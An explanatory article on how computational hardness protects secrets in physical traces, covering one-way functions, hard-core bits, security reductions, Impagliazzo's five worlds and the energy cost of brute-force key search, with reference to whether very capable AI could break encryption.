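# Computational hardness as a barrier to recovering secrets from physical traces, and how far it holds against very capable AI

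## What a trace is and how it can hide a secret

A *trace* is any physical record that depends on a secret. Examples include an encrypted email, the ash of a burnt letter, the power that a chip draws while it handles a password, and the faint radio waves that leak from the chip's wiring. Whether a sufficiently capable mind could always work out a secret from its traces is partly a question about physics and partly one about mathematics. Cryptography, the study of how to protect information from people who can intercept it, has the most precise answers, because cryptographers assume that an adversary already has the trace and ask what the adversary can do with it.

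### Lost, unmeasured or infeasible to compute

Recovery can fail for three reasons, and extra intelligence helps against them to very different degrees.

The information may no longer be in the trace. If someone tears a till receipt so that only the total remains, thousands of different shopping baskets could have produced that total. A clever reader can rank the baskets by plausibility, since people buy more milk than saffron, but can't tell from the scrap which one is right.

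Sometimes a trace holds information that nobody has measured. A person who writes on a notepad leaves dents in the sheet below. A photograph of that sheet taken in flat light shows a blank page, and no analysis of the photograph will recover the words. A lamp held low at one side of the real page would show them at once. Recovering the words this way takes both the cleverness to think of the lamp and access to the page.

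In other cases, the record is complete but recovering the secret takes more computation than anyone can do. For example, the owner of a laptop with an encrypted disk may have forgotten her long random password. She can copy every bit on the disk, and only one password will turn those bits into sensible files. But the only known way to find it is to try candidates, and there are too many for all the computers on Earth to try. Unlike the obstacle posed by the torn receipt, this one could suddenly disappear if somebody found a better method.

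*Information-theoretic secrecy* means that the trace does not contain enough information to determine the secret, so no amount of computing can recover it. *Computational secrecy* means that the trace does determine the secret, but every known way to compute it takes an infeasible amount of work. (Ash is hard to classify, because the chaotic motion of a fire scatters information without strictly destroying it.) Textbooks such as Smart's *Cryptography* make the same distinction, which goes back to 1949. In that year, Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* distinguished "theoretical secrecy", where the enemy has unlimited time and manpower, from "practical secrecy", where a unique solution exists and the only protection is the labour of finding it. More recently, the computer scientist Daniele Micciancio told Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*,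 that an attacker can potentially solve the underlying problems, "but not without taking a very long amount of time".

### Ciphers, keys and hashes

A *cipher* is a procedure that turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. A *key*, usually a short string of random bits, controls the scrambling, and whoever holds the right key can undo it. Designers assume that the adversary knows the procedure. Reyzin, in *Information-Theoretic Encryption*, credits this rule to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who suggested in 1883 that the key is all one can hope to keep secret. Shannon made the same assumption, calling it "pessimistic and hence safe". An AI system that has read every paper published on a cipher has therefore learned nothing that the designers relied on keeping secret.

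In *symmetric encryption*, such as the widely used Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), both parties use the same key, which they must have shared beforehand. *Public-key encryption* removes the need to share a secret key first. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a matching private key for decryption. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) dates the first practical public-key method, the RSA system of Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, to 1977. RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while finding them from their product appears to be very hard. Public-key encryption can offer only computational secrecy, because the published key is itself a trace of the private key and completely determines it.

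A *hash function* uses no key. It turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Designers intend it to be a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but hard to reverse when the input is random. For this reason, websites store hashes of passwords, which let them check a login without keeping the password itself.

A problem's hardness, in the sense used here, is how fast the work of solving it grows with its size. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*³. It takes *exponential time* if the number grows like 2ⁿ. At *n* = 128, *n*³ is about two million and 2ⁿ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Doubling *n* multiplies *n*³ by eight but squares 2ⁿ. Cryptographers look for systems in which the honest user's work is polynomial and the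 attacker's grows faster than any polynomial, so that a slightly longer key adds little work for the user and a great deal for the attacker.

### The one-time pad

The *one-time pad* is a cipher that achieves information-theoretic secrecy. The two parties share a random key in advance, as long as the message, and use it only once. To encrypt, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 whenever a sum exceeds 25.

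Suppose that the message is the day of a meeting, TUE, and the key is KDX. T (19) plus K (10) makes 29, which wraps round to 3, or D. U (20) plus D (3) makes 23, or X. E (4) plus X (23) makes 27, which wraps to 1, or B. The ciphertext is DXB. An eavesdropper who tries every key will certainly come across the right one, but she will also find these:

| Key tried | Key as numbers | Plaintext that DXB then yields |
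|---|---|---|
| KDX | 10, 3, 23 | TUE |
| YGT | 24, 6, 19 | FRI |
| LDO | 11, 3, 14 | SUN |

There are 17,576 three-letter keys and as many three-letter strings, and each key decrypts DXB to a different string. Since all keys were equally likely, DXB is no evidence for one day over another. If the eavesdropper thought beforehand that each day had one chance in seven, she still thinks so. Shannon called this perfect secrecy, meaning that the interception does not change the probabilities of the possible messages. A superintelligence with any amount of computing power would do no better, unless it learned something about the meeting from another source.

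The guarantee fails, however, if the sender reuses the key. Suppose the sender uses KDX again the following week to encrypt MON, producing the ciphertext WRK. Subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the letter-by-letter differences between the two messages. Of the 49 possible pairs of days, only TUE followed by MON has those differences. The two traces together therefore determine both messages, and a patient person with a pencil can find them. American codebreakers exploited the same error in Soviet traffic in the Venona project.

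Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Long messages therefore need long keys, which the sender and receiver must share securely in advance, so almost all encryption in use protects large amounts of data with a short key. With a short key, the number of plausible solutions falls as the ciphertext grows. Shannon's example was simple substitution, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another. Many readings remain plausible with 15 letters of ciphertext, but usually only one does with 50. He estimated the length at which only one remains by dividing the logarithm of the number of keys by the redundancy of the language per letter, which gave about 30 letters. He took the base-10 logarithm of 26! to be about 20, but it is nearer 26.6, which with his figure for redundancy gives 38 letters. Beyond that length, any protection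 has to come from the difficulty of the computation, and simple substitution is easy enough that people solve it as a puzzle.

### Measuring what an attacker does not know

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible values of a secret have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, its entropy is the sum of −*pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* over all the values. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a random 128-bit string has 128 bits.

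Entropy is an average, so it can be high even when a secret is easy to guess. Suppose a person uses the password "0000" half the time and a random 128-bit string the other half. The entropy is about 65 bits, but an attacker with a single guess succeeds half the time. Cryptographers therefore prefer *min-entropy*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely value, given everything the attacker knows. Here it is one bit. The attacker's knowledge matters a good deal when the attacker may be a very capable AI, since the same password can have high min-entropy for a stranger and low min-entropy for someone who has read the owner's diary.

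*Bits of security* measure the protection around a secret. They are the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs, so each extra bit doubles the work. They can differ greatly from min-entropy, which describes the secret itself. A simple substitution cipher, for example, has 26! keys, or about 88 bits of uncertainty, but letter frequencies let a person break it in an evening. Because the definition depends on the best *known* attack, a new attack can lower the number of bits without any change to the system.

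The SHA-256 hashes of a random 128-bit string and a random four-digit PIN show how these quantities interact. Each hash almost certainly matches only one candidate secret, because there are far more possible hashes (2²⁵⁶) than candidates. On ordinary computers, no published attack on the full function does meaningfully better than hashing candidates until one fits. A machine that computes a trillion hashes per second can try all 10,000 PINs (13.3 bits of min-entropy) in ten nanoseconds. The string has 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates, which would take the same machine about 10¹⁹ years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. The string therefore stays hidden and the PIN does not, even though both hashes come from the same function and have the same length.

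A public example dates from 29 November 2026, when, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blockchain entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unreleased paper from the AI company Anthropic. He said he had been briefed on the paper. By 7:10 the next morning, somebody had reversed the hash, most likely by guessing the title rather than by exploiting a flaw in the hash function. A title in technical English, on a subject people were already speculating about, has far less min-entropy than its length suggests. Hoskinson had not added a *salt*, a random string hashed together with the input. A secret 128-bit salt would have kept the title hidden until he chose to reveal it.

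### Could sound cryptography withstand a superintelligence?

That paper and three others appeared on 30 November, after two weeks of rumours. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that these included false claims that RSA had been broken. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) saw no immediate threat in the result but warned against dismissing it, and the underlying disagreement predates the news.

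On one view, good cryptography could keep messages private even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues this from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the work that any method of solving them must do. A sound cipher forces the attacker to solve a hard problem, and the problem's difficulty does not depend on who is trying to solve it. In a common thought experiment, two people discard their computers and build devices that run only a text editor and a cipher, joined by a wire. An eavesdropper on the wire, however clever, must either break the cipher or gain access to one of the devices.

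*Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025), a post on a complexity theory blog, adds a reason why AI in particular might struggle. Machine learning succeeded at Go, translation and protein folding by finding structure and discarding noise, but ciphertext is meant to look like pure noise, so learning algorithms have "no hook". The post presents this as the beginnings of a theory, without a formal statement, and the argument applies better to some systems than others. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) points out that AES and SHA-256 contain a lot of "muddle" and little mathematics, whereas RSA and other public-key systems have plenty of mathematical structure that a new discovery might exploit. Schneier (2018) made the same distinction in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, where he imagined aliens with superior mathematics. He thought they might break public-key cryptography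 but could not imagine them breaking symmetric encryption.

The opposing view starts from the fact that nobody has proved any of this hardness. Pebblebed concedes that the central conjecture of the field, P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved efficiently), remains open. This is a larger concession than the essay allows, because the security of every cipher with a short key rests on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved statement that no feasible algorithm solves a given problem on typical instances. So far, that has meant only that people have not found one. AI Frontiers argues that AI could search much harder. An attack either recovers the key or does not, which gives developers the clear signal they need to train models by trial and error. AI would also have little human competition, since the main archive for cryptographic research received around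 2,300 papers in 2025. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, said that it "would be a miracle" if all current cryptography survived intact. More searching could also strengthen the case for hardness, though. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's hope that problems which survive AI attack will deserve more confidence than they do today.

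Sceptics also object that attackers rarely try to break the mathematics. They steal the key, read the screen, or record the sound of the keyboard. Defenders of cryptography reply that needing access to the device limits an attacker, and that people can guard a device. Both points seem right. Users can lose their secrets even when the cipher withstands every attack on its mathematics, so a strong cipher protects a secret only if the key is unpredictable and the devices at both ends are secure.

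Operators of power grids and telephone networks use cryptographic keys to authenticate commands and software updates, and whoever recovers those keys can impersonate the operator. Governments encrypt weapons designs. AI companies encrypt stored copies of their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, and a thief who could decrypt a copy would have the system without paying to train it and without the company's safeguards. An operator can replace a stolen key, but nobody can make a weapons design secret again once an adversary has read it. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, told Metz that a practical attack on RSA with existing machines would be "very, very serious", because governments and companies would have to update vast parts of the world's communications quickly. Past replacements have been slow, and AI Frontiers cites an estimate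 from the US standards institute NIST of 10 to 20 years for bringing a new algorithm into general use.

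## How a hardness assumption supports a claim of secrecy

Cryptographers usually assume that one particular function is hard to invert, and from this they prove the much stronger claim that an eavesdropper learns nothing useful about a message. These proofs cover any attacker that runs as a program, including AI systems, but they do not prove the assumption itself.

### What makes a function one-way

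Let *f* be a function that turns an *n*-bit secret *x* into a trace *f*(*x*). For a hash, *x* is the input. For a cipher, *x* can be the key, and *f*(*x*) the ciphertext of a message that the attacker already knows. The function is *one-way* if a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time and if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm *A* and every constant *c*,

Pr[ *f*(*A*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*) ] < 1/*n*ᶜ

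for all sufficiently large *n*, where *x* is a uniformly random *n*-bit string.

*A* is the attacker, or inverter. It can make random choices, and it sees only the trace and the length *n*. It succeeds if it finds any input that produces the trace, even if it isn't the original. This rule excludes cases like the torn till receipt from the definition. A function that sends every input to zero hides *x* perfectly, but it isn't one-way, because any guess is a valid answer.

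The probability is taken over both the random choice of *x* and the inverter's coin tosses, so a one-way function may have some inputs that are easy to recover, as long as they are rare. Cryptographers call a probability *negligible* if it eventually falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every *c*. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not, because an attacker with *n*¹⁰ targets, which is still a polynomial number, could expect to recover one of them.

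"Every algorithm" includes methods that nobody has thought of yet, so if the assumption is true, no AI system will ever find a polynomial-time inverter. Many cryptographers use a stricter version that also allows the attacker some precomputed advice for each *n*, which covers a model trained at great expense against a single key size. The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently large", because the definition describes how difficulty grows and does not establish that inversion is hard at 128 or 256 bits.

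A function is *weakly* one-way if every efficient inverter fails on some noticeable share of inputs. Multiplying two random numbers of equal length is a plausible example. Many of the products have mostly small factors and are easy to split, but at 512 bits about one pair in 126,000 consists of two primes. As Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, recall, Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a weakly one-way function is enough to build an ordinary one. The construction applies the function to many independent inputs and publishes all the outputs. An inverter that fails on one input in 1,000 would get through 20,000 independent ones with a probability of about two in a billion. (Yao's proof also handles inverters that attack the outputs jointly.)

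### From hard to invert to revealing nothing

A one-way function can still reveal much of its input. If *f* is one-way, then so is *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*x*₁, *f*(*x*₂)), because anyone who inverts *g* must invert *f*. Yet the output of *g* includes *x*₁, the first half of the secret, in full.

A *hard-core bit* closes part of this gap. It is easy to compute from *x*, but no efficient algorithm can guess it from *f*(*x*) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed how to get one from any one-way function. Their construction adds a random *n*-bit string *r*, published beside *f*(*x*). The hard-core bit, written *b*(*x*, *r*), is 0 if *x* has an even number of 1s in the positions where *r* has a 1, and 1 if it has an odd number.

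The proof turns any good guesser of *b*(*x*, *r*) into an inverter for *f*. If the guesser is always right, the inverter runs it on a string *r* whose only 1 is in position *i*. The output is the *i*-th bit of *x*, so *n* such runs recover all of *x*.

A guesser that is right for 90 percent of strings might fail on exactly those special strings. The inverter therefore picks a random *r* and queries the guesser on both *r* and *r* with its *i*-th bit flipped. The true answers differ exactly when the *i*-th bit of *x* is 1. Each query on its own is random, so the guesser answers both correctly at least 80 percent of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of *r* determines the bit.

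If the guesser is right only 51 percent of the time, asking it two questions per vote introduces too many errors. In the standard proof, the inverter instead guesses the answers for a few random strings. Adding strings together adds their answers, so 20 guesses supply the answers for more than a million combined strings, and each vote then needs only one question. The inverter tries every possible set of 20 guesses, about a million in all, and checks each resulting *x* by computing *f*(*x*).

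Hard-core bits can be used to build encryption. When *f* is a permutation, meaning that it maps the *n*-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves, an efficient observer cannot tell the string formed by *f*(*x*), *r* and the hard-core bit from random bits. This string is one bit longer than the random input that produced it. A function that stretches a random seed in this way is a *pseudorandom generator*, and repeating the step turns a short key into a pad of any length. The sender adds the pad to the message, as in the one-time pad. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby used a more complex construction to build such a generator from any one-way function.

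Cryptographers define the resulting secrecy with a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, and the sender encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The encryption has *indistinguishability* if no efficient attacker can identify which message was encrypted with a probability noticeably above one half. With a truly random pad, the probability is exactly one half. An efficient attacker who did noticeably better against the pseudorandom pad could tell the two kinds of pad apart, which would contradict the assumption that the generator is secure.

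The game also covers partial knowledge. Suppose an attacker could learn from a ciphertext only whether the letter mentions a hospital. She would choose one message that does and one that doesn't, and win every time. The messages have equal length because ordinary encryption does not hide their length.

### From reading a message to factoring a number

A *security reduction* is a procedure that turns a successful attacker into a solver for the hard problem. The following example uses squaring modulo *N*, which Michael Rabin proposed for cryptography in 1979.

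Bob picks two large primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. He publishes their product *N* and keeps the primes secret. To send him one bit, Alice picks a random *x* that is a square modulo *N*, and a random string *r*. She sends *x*² mod *N*, *r*, and her message bit, which she flips if *b*(*x*, *r*) is 1.

In a small example, *N* is 77 and *x* is 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, which leaves remainder 23 on division by 77. In binary, 67 is 1000011. If *r* is 0100110, the two strings share a 1 in just one position, so *b*(*x*, *r*) is 1. To send a 0, Alice therefore flips it to 1 and transmits 23, 0100110 and 1. Bob knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so he can take square roots of 23 modulo each prime and combine them. Of the four roots modulo 77, only 67 is a square modulo 77, so he knows *x* is 67. He then computes that *b*(*x*, *r*) is 1 and flips the last bit back to 0.

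Suppose now that Eve has a program that reads Alice's bits correctly 60 percent of the time. Anyone could use it to factor *N*:

1. Pick a random number *z* and compute *y* = *z*² mod *N*.
2. Make up ciphertexts by combining *y* with random strings *r* and random final bits, and run Eve's program on them. If the final bit is 1, flip the program's answer. The result is a guess at *b*(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the root of *y* that is itself a square. The made-up ciphertexts look just like Alice's, so on average 60 percent of the guesses are right.
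3. Use the Goldreich–Levin procedure to recover *x* from these guesses.
4. Compare *x* with *z*. Both have the square *y*, so *N* divides (*x* − *z*)(*x* + *z*). Half the time it divides neither bracket alone, and then *x* − *z* shares exactly one prime with *N*.

In the toy case, *z* = 32 also has the square 23 modulo 77. The difference 67 − 32 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77.

The argument uses only the outputs of Eve's program, so it applies equally to a page of code and a very large neural network. Reading Alice's bits is at least as hard as factoring numbers of this kind.

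The reduction does not prove that factoring is hard. If somebody published a fast factoring method tomorrow, every step above would remain correct, but Alice's messages would be readable. The solver must also run Eve's program many times, and the number of runs grows as her advantage shrinks. If a break taking 2⁶⁰ steps yields a factoring method taking 2⁹⁰, and known methods already factor *N* in 2⁸⁰, the proof does not rule out such a break for an *N* of that size. AES and SHA-256 have no comparable reduction to a problem that mathematicians studied for other reasons. The assumption is that the functions themselves are hard to break, and the evidence for it is that attacks have failed.

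The proof also assumes limits on what the attacker can see. Suppose Bob's device decrypts whatever anyone sends it, and Eve can read the results. She can then attack the scheme with the same mathematics that proved it secure against an eavesdropper. She picks her own *z* and submits *z*² mod *N*, a string *r* whose only 1 is in position *i*, and a final 0. The device returns the *i*-th bit of *x*. In the toy case, seven such queries give her every bit of 67, and step 4 then gives her the primes.

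### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If P = NP, no function is one-way. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explains that a candidate input is easy to check by applying *f*, so finding one would be easy too. The attacker would work bit by bit, asking first whether any input that starts with 0 produces the trace and, if so, whether one that starts with 00 does. A 256-bit secret takes about 256 such questions.

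Computational secrecy requires P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP isn't sufficient because it only implies that NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case. One such problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Because 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Yet Liu and Pass note that a random formula with 1,000*n* clauses almost certainly has no solution, so a program that always prints "no" is almost always right on such formulas.

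The examples of hardness in Pebblebed's essay (planning a route, satisfying a formula, packing a bag) are all NP-complete, a term that describes how hard their hardest instances are. Encryption requires *average-case hardness*, meaning difficulty on randomly drawn instances. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a public-key cipher on the bag-packing problem in 1978, and Adi Shamir broke it in 1982. The cipher's instances had to include a hidden shortcut for the recipient, which made them much easier than the hardest ones.

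Whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for NP is an open question. The best partial answer concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class that also contains problems with alternating "there is" and "for all" conditions. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then every one can be solved in the worst case in time 2 to the power *O*(*n*/log *n*), as Goldberg, Hu and colleagues explain in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026). That is only somewhat faster than exhaustive search, and cryptographers would like the conclusion to be polynomial time. Goldberg and colleagues show that reaching that conclusion is equivalent to proving a statement about estimating the lengths of short programs. They also show that the statement can't be proved by any argument that would work unchanged if every computer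 had access to the same black box, which excludes many standard techniques.

For some problems, hardness in the worst case implies hardness in typical cases. One is solving linear equations *Mx* = *y* over a finite field, where *M* is fixed and invertible. A difficult *y* can be handled by picking a uniformly random *s*, solving the equations for *y* + *Ms* instead, and subtracting *s* from the answer. Because *y* + *Ms* is uniformly random, an algorithm that works for typical right-hand sides can be used to solve the equations for all of them. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) derives relaxed kinds of one-wayness this way, including one in which the hard matrix may depend on the attacker. However, linear equations can be solved in polynomial time, so the attacker's disadvantage is modest. Lattice problems put the attacker at a greater disadvantage.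 A reader's comment under *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* cites Miklós Ajtai's proof that random instances of certain lattice problems are as hard as the worst instances of other lattice problems. Nobody has shown that the problems in this second group are NP-complete.

P ≠ NP is unproved, and according to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), neither people nor machines have a viable approach to proving it. Nobody has even ruled out an algorithm for satisfiability whose running time grows only as *n*². A proof would have to exclude every possible algorithm, including ones that do nothing resembling a search, and claimed proofs tend to fail at this step. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected a published proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods. One commenter on the 2026 post was more hopeful about machines,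 since the shortest proof might combine several fields that no single person has mastered. The largest recent claim is of a faster algorithm rather than a proof of hardness. Aaronson (2026) describes an OpenAI model's algorithm for 3-SAT as taking time roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), which would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis but is still far from polynomial.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) sorted the open possibilities into five worlds and illustrated them with a Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate his pupil Gauss in class. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer Grouse can present himself.

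| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do | Encryption with short keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Nothing, since Gauss can solve whatever Grouse can check | No |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but are hard to find | Spend a week finding a problem that takes Gauss more than a day | No |
| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but one-way functions do not exist | Pose problems that neither of them can solve | No |
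| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Pose a hard problem and then reveal the answer | Yes, if the parties already share a key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on a problem and its answer with another pupil while Gauss listens | Yes, even between strangers |

Average-case hardness isn't sufficient either. In Pessiland, neither an eavesdropper nor the honest users can solve some puzzles, contrary to AI Frontiers' description of the first three worlds as places where an eavesdropper can solve any puzzle. A problem that nobody can answer doesn't help Bob prove that he is Bob. Cryptography needs hard problems that come with a known solution, and any efficient way of producing them is a one-way function from the setter's random choices to the problem. The one-time pad works in all five worlds. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) says that almost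 all other classical cryptography implies one-way functions, while some quantum cryptography might exist without them.

According to AI Frontiers, most specialists expect that the real world is either Minicrypt or Cryptomania. One-way functions look safe because many different ways of scrambling an input seem hard to reverse, and it would be surprising if all of them failed. But public-key encryption relies on a few highly structured problems. In 1995 Impagliazzo thought the real world was closest to Cryptomania, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best" and wrote that confidence in the hardness of factoring rested on "our ignorance" of a good method. Matthew Green added a similar reservation to the hope that Willison quoted, saying that AI might undermine all the hard problems or that the world might turn out to be Minicrypt.

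People in Minicrypt could still hash passwords, sign software updates and encrypt with keys they had exchanged in person, but two strangers could not agree on a key over the internet. AI Frontiers describes how trusted intermediaries could hand out keys on physical cards, as mobile carriers do with SIM cards. These intermediaries could read their customers' messages. Splitting the role among five providers, so that at least three would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key, would reduce that risk.

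To show that this is our world, someone would need a way to break every possible method of agreeing on a key, including those nobody has invented. A run of AI attacks on particular public-key schemes would not be enough. Impagliazzo doubted that all methods of agreeing on a key have a neat common description, so it was unclear to him how one could start.

### One-way functions and short programs

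In the 1980s, Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. It treats the start of its input as a program and runs that program on the rest. The construction is artificial, and for decades nobody had a natural problem whose hardness was equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. Liu and Pass found one in *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity *K*ᵗ(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps, where *t* is a fixed polynomial in the string's length. A very short program can print a million zeros, but fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

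Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if *K*ᵗ, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within time *t*, is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial *p*, every efficient algorithm gets *K*ᵗ wrong on at least a 1/*p*(*n*) share of *n*-bit strings.

The proof that hardness gives a one-way function uses a function that takes a length ℓ and a program, cuts the program to its first ℓ bits, runs it for *t* steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert this function could find the shortest program for a given string by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion worked. If *K*ᵗ is hard to compute, the function must therefore be at least weakly one-way, and Yao's theorem shows that any weakly one-way function can be turned into a strongly one-way function.

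The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. Each of its outputs can be produced by a short program, consisting of the generator's code and the seed, while random strings almost never can. An algorithm for *K*ᵗ would therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. But an algorithm that is only usually right might fail on exactly the pseudorandom strings, since they are a tiny minority of all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this by building a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's entropy, so it has too many outputs for the algorithm to be wrong on all of them.

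The theorem replaces one unproved statement with another, but it clarifies what the absence of one-way functions would mean. Without them, Impagliazzo noted, a general method could learn the behaviour of an unknown algorithm from samples of its inputs and outputs, and another could compress the output of any known random process almost down to its entropy. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) cites later work that calls Pessiland a "wonderland for learning". The fact that today's AI systems learn a great deal from text and images is not evidence against one-way functions, which require only that there be some efficient process that no learner can learn.

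### Why good solvers have not broken cryptography

Programs now find excellent solutions to the travelling salesman problem and solve many of the satisfiability problems that arise in industry, although both problems are NP-complete. Yet the main ciphers remain unbroken. In *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this puzzling situation Optiland, "where only the problems we want to be hard are hard".

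Fortnow's tentative explanation was that machine learning works by compression and that ciphertext has nothing to compress. Strictly, though, a terabyte of zeros encrypted with AES can be compressed to a few kilobytes, containing the cipher's code, the key and an instruction to encrypt zeros. Nobody knows how to find that description without the key. Liu and Pass's theorem supports a restated version of Fortnow's idea, which is that secrecy with short keys requires that short descriptions exist and that no efficient algorithm finds them.

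In *rethinking hueristica* (2024), Fortnow noted that we seem to live in both Heuristica, because so many NP problems can be solved in practice, and Cryptomania, because encryption works, even though the definitions rule out living in both. He concluded that Heuristica is the wrong description, since solving the problems that come up in practice is different from solving random instances of every NP problem. Researchers who build satisfiability solvers had suggested to him that the hard problems are the ones people design to be hard, though he did not know how to state that mathematically. But in the comments below the post, one reader pointed out that small formulas that defeat every solver are easy to write, and that developers ignore them because industry never needs them solved. Another thought that solvers fail often and that people seldom publish the failures.

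A satisfiability formula derived from a chip design contains regularities that solvers can exploit, because engineers wanted the chip to work and to be understandable. Anyone can also write breaking AES as a satisfiability formula and give it to the same solver, but the designers of AES worked to eliminate usable regularities.

Impagliazzo presumed that everyday processes do not use great amounts of computation to produce difficult problems. Nobody designed fires or paper shredders to resist computation. Far fewer people have tried to reverse their effects than have attacked AES, so past failures to reconstruct a burned or shredded document are weaker evidence that the task is infeasible.

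### Five conditions for an unrecoverable secret

A claim that computational hardness makes a secret unrecoverable from its trace needs all of the following to be true.

1. The secret has high min-entropy, given everything else the attacker knows. The definition of a one-way function assumes a uniformly random input, and people's passwords and letters are nothing like that. An attacker who can list the plausible secrets needs no inverter, because she can try them all, as with the hashed PIN.

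2. Inverting the function is hard on average at the size in use. A theorem about sufficiently large *n* doesn't settle whether 256 bits is large enough, and NP-completeness doesn't settle whether a typical instance is hard. The case for a particular size has to come from the cost of the best known attack.

3. The trace contains only the function's output. Bob's helpful decryption device broke this condition, and a chip whose power use varies with the key breaks it too. *The Observer World* (2026), a preprint, observes that the five worlds differ in what is hard to compute and share the same assumptions about what an attacker can see. Even a proof that we live in Cryptomania would therefore not protect a key that leaks through the power supply.

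4. No other copy of the secret exists within the attacker's reach. The proofs concern the path from *f*(*x*) back to *x*. They have no bearing on a backup, a draft in another folder, or a colleague who remembers what the letter said.

5. The assumption holds for as long as the secret matters. An attacker can store a trace and wait for better algorithms or machines, which is harmless if the secret is a meeting place for tomorrow and serious if it is a weapons design. In 1995 Impagliazzo considered it impossible to choose public-key sizes that would still be secure in 20 years, because number-theoretic algorithms had improved so much in the previous 20.

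## What exhaustive search costs under the laws of physics

For AES with a random key, no published attack does much better than trying the keys one after another. That search takes the energy and computing time of one trial multiplied by the number of keys. A more intelligent attacker can design better chips and build more power stations, but as long as trying keys is the best method, she can't reduce the number of trials.

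Time limits an exhaustive search less than energy does, because an attacker can divide a classical search among many machines. Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* gives the example of a 64-bit key and a processor that needs five nanoseconds per trial. One processor would take about 3,000 years to try every key, but 65,536 of them would take 16 days. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key within a year would require about 5 × 10²² processors. Adding processors shortens the search without reducing the total energy it uses, so estimates of the physical limits usually start from energy.

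### Landauer's bound

A computer erases a bit when it overwrites it without keeping a record of the old value. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the lost information must move elsewhere. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that it ends up in the microscopic motion of molecules, so the surroundings gain entropy and heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules.

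Suppose a machine erases only one bit for each key it tries. Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, derives this figure from a counter that steps through the keys and must reset one bit per step on average.

| Key length | Number of keys | Minimum energy at 3 K | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁶ J (2.7 TWh) | A one-gigawatt power station running for just under four months |
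| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ J | The Sun's whole output for nearly 3 × 10²⁰ years |

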